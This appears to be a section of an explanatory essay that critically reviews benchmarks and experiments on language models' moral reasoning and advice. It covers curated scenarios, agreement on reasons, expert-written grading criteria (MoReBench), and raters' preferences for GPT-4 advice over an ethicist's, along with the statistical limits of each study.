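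Researchers also usually prepare their scenarios so thoroughly that the model hardly has to identify what matters. In an appendix to the longer 2025 version, Kilov and colleagues describe how this happens. Writers keep only details that clearly matter, use loaded words like "steal", frame the story as a dilemma, and leave out distracting facts such as the weather. Readers then assume that whatever remains is relevant. In one published scenario, a policeman can start a project to remove graffiti, but the text states that this requires covering murals "that have artistic value", so nobody has to work out what the problem is.

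Snoswell and colleagues say that preparing the case does 99% of the work for the model. The figure is rhetorical, but the concern is reasonable. Defenders of such benchmarks can point out that the human judges read the same text, so the comparison is fair, if narrow. Chatbot users also prepare their own cases, but they may leave out whatever makes them look bad, and a good adviser would notice the omission.

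### Finding what matters in an untidy story

Kilov and colleagues tested whether this preparation makes models look better than they are. In their first experiment, six models and 22 ordinary people responded to 12 published scenarios. Both groups listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and identified what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses on each of these five tasks, without being told which came from a model.

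The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with less loaded language and some irrelevant detail. It included responses from professional philosophers, and 586 new raters compared the pairs.

The researchers analysed the choices with a *Bradley–Terry model*, which gives every source of responses a score β. With ordinary people's score set to zero, the probability that a rater prefers a model's response to the human one is

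1 / (1 + e^(−β))

GPT-4o's score of 0.33 for identifying relevant features therefore means that it would win about 58% of the time. The table converts all the published scores for that task:

| Source | Preferred to ordinary people, published scenarios | Preferred to ordinary people, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
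| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Philosophers | – | No significant difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighting the features of the new scenarios, but no model did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks may overestimate models' moral reasoning.

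They may be right, but the irrelevant detail wasn't the only thing that changed. The researchers chose the best of several human responses to each scenario, so each experiment compares the models with just 12 human responses. If the second 12 happened to be better, every model would appear to get worse at once. The raters also changed, from mostly North Americans to mostly British people. A more convincing test would compare responses to a tidy and an untidy version of the same story. All six models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

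The raters often disagreed. On average, 72% of them sided with the majority in the first experiment and 73% in the second. Random choices would have produced about 61% and 64%, rather than 50%, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If opinion had been split 70–30 on every comparison, the figures would have been 71% or 72%. So this attempt to assess more than whether verdicts match relies on quality judgments that divide people about as much as the 70–30 dilemmas do.

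The raters didn't prefer the philosophers either. Philosophers may be no better at these tasks, or people without training may not recognise when they are. The Bradley–Terry analysis also has no term for the scenario or the rater, so its p-values don't properly account for how the results might differ with another 12 stories.

### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models for reasons as well as verdicts. They selected 500 items from ETHICS, an older benchmark of short moral questions, and had three annotators answer each one. For three of the five question types, annotators and models chose their reasons from a fixed list.

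Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict of three annotators on 88.3% to 88.9% of items. These scores should be compared with how often a new person would match that majority. Two annotators agreed on 88.1% of items, which implies that a new person would match the majority on between 88% and 93%, depending on how the disagreements were spread across the items. The models may therefore be slightly worse than a person or about as good.

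The paper's kappas are misleading here. They are as high as 0.857 between a model and the majority, compared with 0.755 among the annotators. The 0.857 implies chance agreement of only about 22%, which is too low for questions with two options, presumably because the calculation pooled the differently named verdicts from all five types of question. With the chance level implied by the annotators' kappa, the best model's kappa would be about 0.77.

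When annotators could choose several reasons, Machidon and colleagues measured the *Jaccard overlap*, the number of reasons two parties share divided by the number of different reasons they give in total. If Anna chooses harm and honesty and a model chooses harm and respect, they share one reason out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. When annotators could choose only one reason, the score is the fraction of items on which both parties chose the same one.

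| Reasons for | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the three leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs, several allowed | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Duties and excuses, several allowed | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Duties and excuses, main reason | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| What people deserve, one reason | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The overlap between a model and a person is low, but it is 83% to 89% of the overlap between two people. The middle column also includes four smaller open models, so the leading models may come closer. The title's claim that agreement on verdicts doesn't guarantee agreement on reasons is correct, but it also applies to two people.

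The better evidence that models differ from people is in the reasons they favour. In one item, a driver claims not to owe a toll because the car is stolen. The annotators and models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across the questions about excuses, people's most common choice was "irrelevant", at 37.9%, while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. Models also mentioned promises much less often than people did.

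Only five annotators supplied the human answers, three per item, and they share a broadly Central European background. If they divided the items evenly, each gave a fifth of the answers, so one person's habit of choosing "irrelevant" over "morally wrong" could move the human shares by up to 20 points. The gap between people and models in "morally wrong" must be at least 19 points, since people chose it less often than "irrelevant", but it may not be much larger. Three annotators per item are also too few to show whether an unusual reason is one person's quirk or a common minority view. Only a larger panel could show that people in general reason differently from these models.

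The reason a model gives may not be what produced its verdict, either. None of the 69 papers surveyed by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether a model's justification was the basis for its judgment.

### Scoring reasoning against experts' criteria

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) assesses a model's reasoning without naming a correct verdict. It has 1,000 scenarios with 23,018 criteria, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. In about 59% of the scenarios the model advises a person, and in the rest it has to act itself. Each criterion describes something good reasoning should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for something essential.

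Another language model, GPT-oss-120b, checks the tested model's reasoning against each criterion. The score is based on the total weight of the criteria met. For Finn's case, an expert might give +3 for noticing that he mentions the walks only when asked, +2 for considering that he is entitled to friendships, and −3 for suggesting that his partner secretly follow him. A response that does only the first and last totals zero. A second version of the score adjusts for length, with 1,000 characters as the standard, so that a model can't gain simply by listing everything.

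Models met more than 80% of the criteria about avoiding harm but fewer than half of those about logical process, such as weighing one consideration against another. The largest models didn't consistently beat medium-sized ones. Handoko and colleagues suggest that larger models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and some developers release only summaries of their models' reasoning. The benchmark can therefore underrate a model that reasons well but shows little of its reasoning.

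The automatic grader has a macro-F1 of 76.29%, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It was presumably compared with human judgments, but the announcement doesn't say whose, or how well two people would agree on the same criteria. Without that human baseline, we can't tell whether 76% is close to the best possible score or well below it. Random errors would partly cancel out over the roughly 23 criteria per scenario, but a bias towards a certain style of writing would not.

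Experts can also disagree about how much weight each criterion deserves, even when they agree on which criteria each response meets. Suppose one response mentions only Finn's secrecy and another mentions only his right to have friends. Under the weights above, the first response wins by 3 to 2. Another philosopher might give secrecy +1 and friendship +3, and then the second response would win by 3 to 1.

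A second expert reviewed each set of criteria in MoReBench, which should catch oversights. But an expert editing a colleague's list will probably disagree with it less than one writing a list from scratch. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* (2025) describes an early medical program, MedEthEx, that learned from one ethicist's verdicts and could not learn from two who disagreed. MoReBench has many more experts, but each scenario still gets a single list. Its developers could test whether this affects the models' ranking by having two philosophers write separate lists for 100 scenarios.

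One part of MoReBench makes some of this disagreement explicit by asking models to reason within one of five named moral theories, such as utilitarianism, in 150 scenarios. Two philosophers who reject each other's theories may still agree on whether a model has applied utilitarianism correctly. This tests whether a model can follow a theory, but doesn't settle which theory an adviser should use. The experts were mostly from Western countries, so their lists may leave out considerations that matter elsewhere.

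### Asking people which advice they prefer

Researchers can also show people the advice and ask how good it is. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who answers readers' letters in the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but not significantly more nuanced.

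GPT-4o may have seen some of the columns in training. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) avoided this problem by choosing 20 letters that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. Their raters were ordinary people, business students at Wharton, and a panel of academics and clergy.

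When raters saw one piece of advice at a time, they found the two sources about equally useful. GPT-4 scored 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale (95% interval −0.26 to 0.48). When they saw both and had to choose, without knowing the source, they chose GPT-4's advice 57% of the time. The experts chose it 55.5% of the time, but only 11 of them made this comparison. Their interval, converted from log-odds, runs from about 34% to 75%, which is consistent with a clear preference for either adviser.

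According to Terwiesch in Penn Today, Appiah's explanation for the result is that the AI is persuasive and has found a "cultural average". If so, preference ratings have the same weakness as agreement scores, because advice close to the average view will offend few raters. Appiah may sometimes have given readers advice that was right but less welcome.

Whether people accept advice may not depend much on the reasons given for it. In *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, participants accepted advice with reasons no more readily than advice without them, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human.

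Style also affects how people judge moral advice. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 286 American adults compare ten pairs of explanations of why an act was wrong or not. GPT-4 wrote one explanation in each pair, and the researchers chose the other from the best answers by 68 undergraduates in a philosophy class. Without knowing the source, participants rated GPT-4's explanations higher on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes these ratings to the language. When Aharoni and colleagues then asked participants which explanations came from a computer, they did better than chance, so the wording evidently differed.

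### What people believe about the source

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) had 230 participants read justifications by humans and by GPT-3.5 models for decisions in 60 scenarios, some of them about sacrificing one person to save several. Participants guessed the source and said whether they agreed. They identified the source correctly 64% of the time with the older model and 71% with the newer one.

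In the hardest dilemmas, where the decision-maker would have to harm someone directly, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones, though the difference was significant only for the newer model. Participants also agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, whatever the real source, but in the hardest dilemmas this effect was significant only for the older model.

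The participants were guessing whether a machine wrote the advice, so their reaction to the advice could have shaped their guess, rather than the other way around. Someone who dislikes a cold calculation about how many lives to save may conclude that a machine wrote it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports that people expect AI to be more utilitarian, which would encourage that guess.

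Experiments that assign the label at random don't have this problem. In *Me vs. the machine*, people rated the same piece of general advice as less effective and lower in quality when the researchers said that ChatGPT had written it. Meincke and colleagues found a similar effect for moral advice in an experiment with 642 people:

| What participants saw | Chose AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, before any advice | 27.4% |
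| Both pieces of advice, with sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without sources | 53.7% |

Naming the sources lowered the AI's share by about seven points, although the advice was the same. Part of the larger increase, from 27.4% to 46.8%, may come from the change in question, because the first group said whose advice they would prefer to receive, while the others said which advice was more useful.

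Whether researchers should hide the source of the advice depends on what they want to know. Hiding it gives a fairer comparison of the texts, but people who consult a chatbot know the advice comes from an AI and may discount good advice for that reason.

### Raters and dilemmas are samples here too

An average preference conceals a lot of disagreement. Meincke and colleagues publish estimates of how much participants and dilemmas varied in the two conditions with advice. These estimates imply that, with the sources hidden, a participant one standard deviation more favourable to AI than average would choose its advice about 70% of the time on a typical dilemma, while one equally far below average would choose it 38% of the time. The rate varies almost as much between dilemmas, from 39% to 69% for a typical participant.

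With more than 200 people in each condition, differences between participants largely average out. But there are only 20 dilemmas, and the variation among them alone gives the typical preference for AI a 95% interval of roughly 47% to 61%. The observed 53.7% is therefore compatible with no preference across other dilemmas of this kind. Thousands more raters would hardly narrow the interval, just as more dilemmas couldn't make up for having only five judges.

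Meincke and colleagues treat both raters and dilemmas as random, which most moral benchmarks do not do, but their study has only one human adviser. Another ethicist might have written more persuasive replies to the same letters, or given the opposite advice. A study of whether people prefer a model's advice to that of ethicists in general would need several ethicists.
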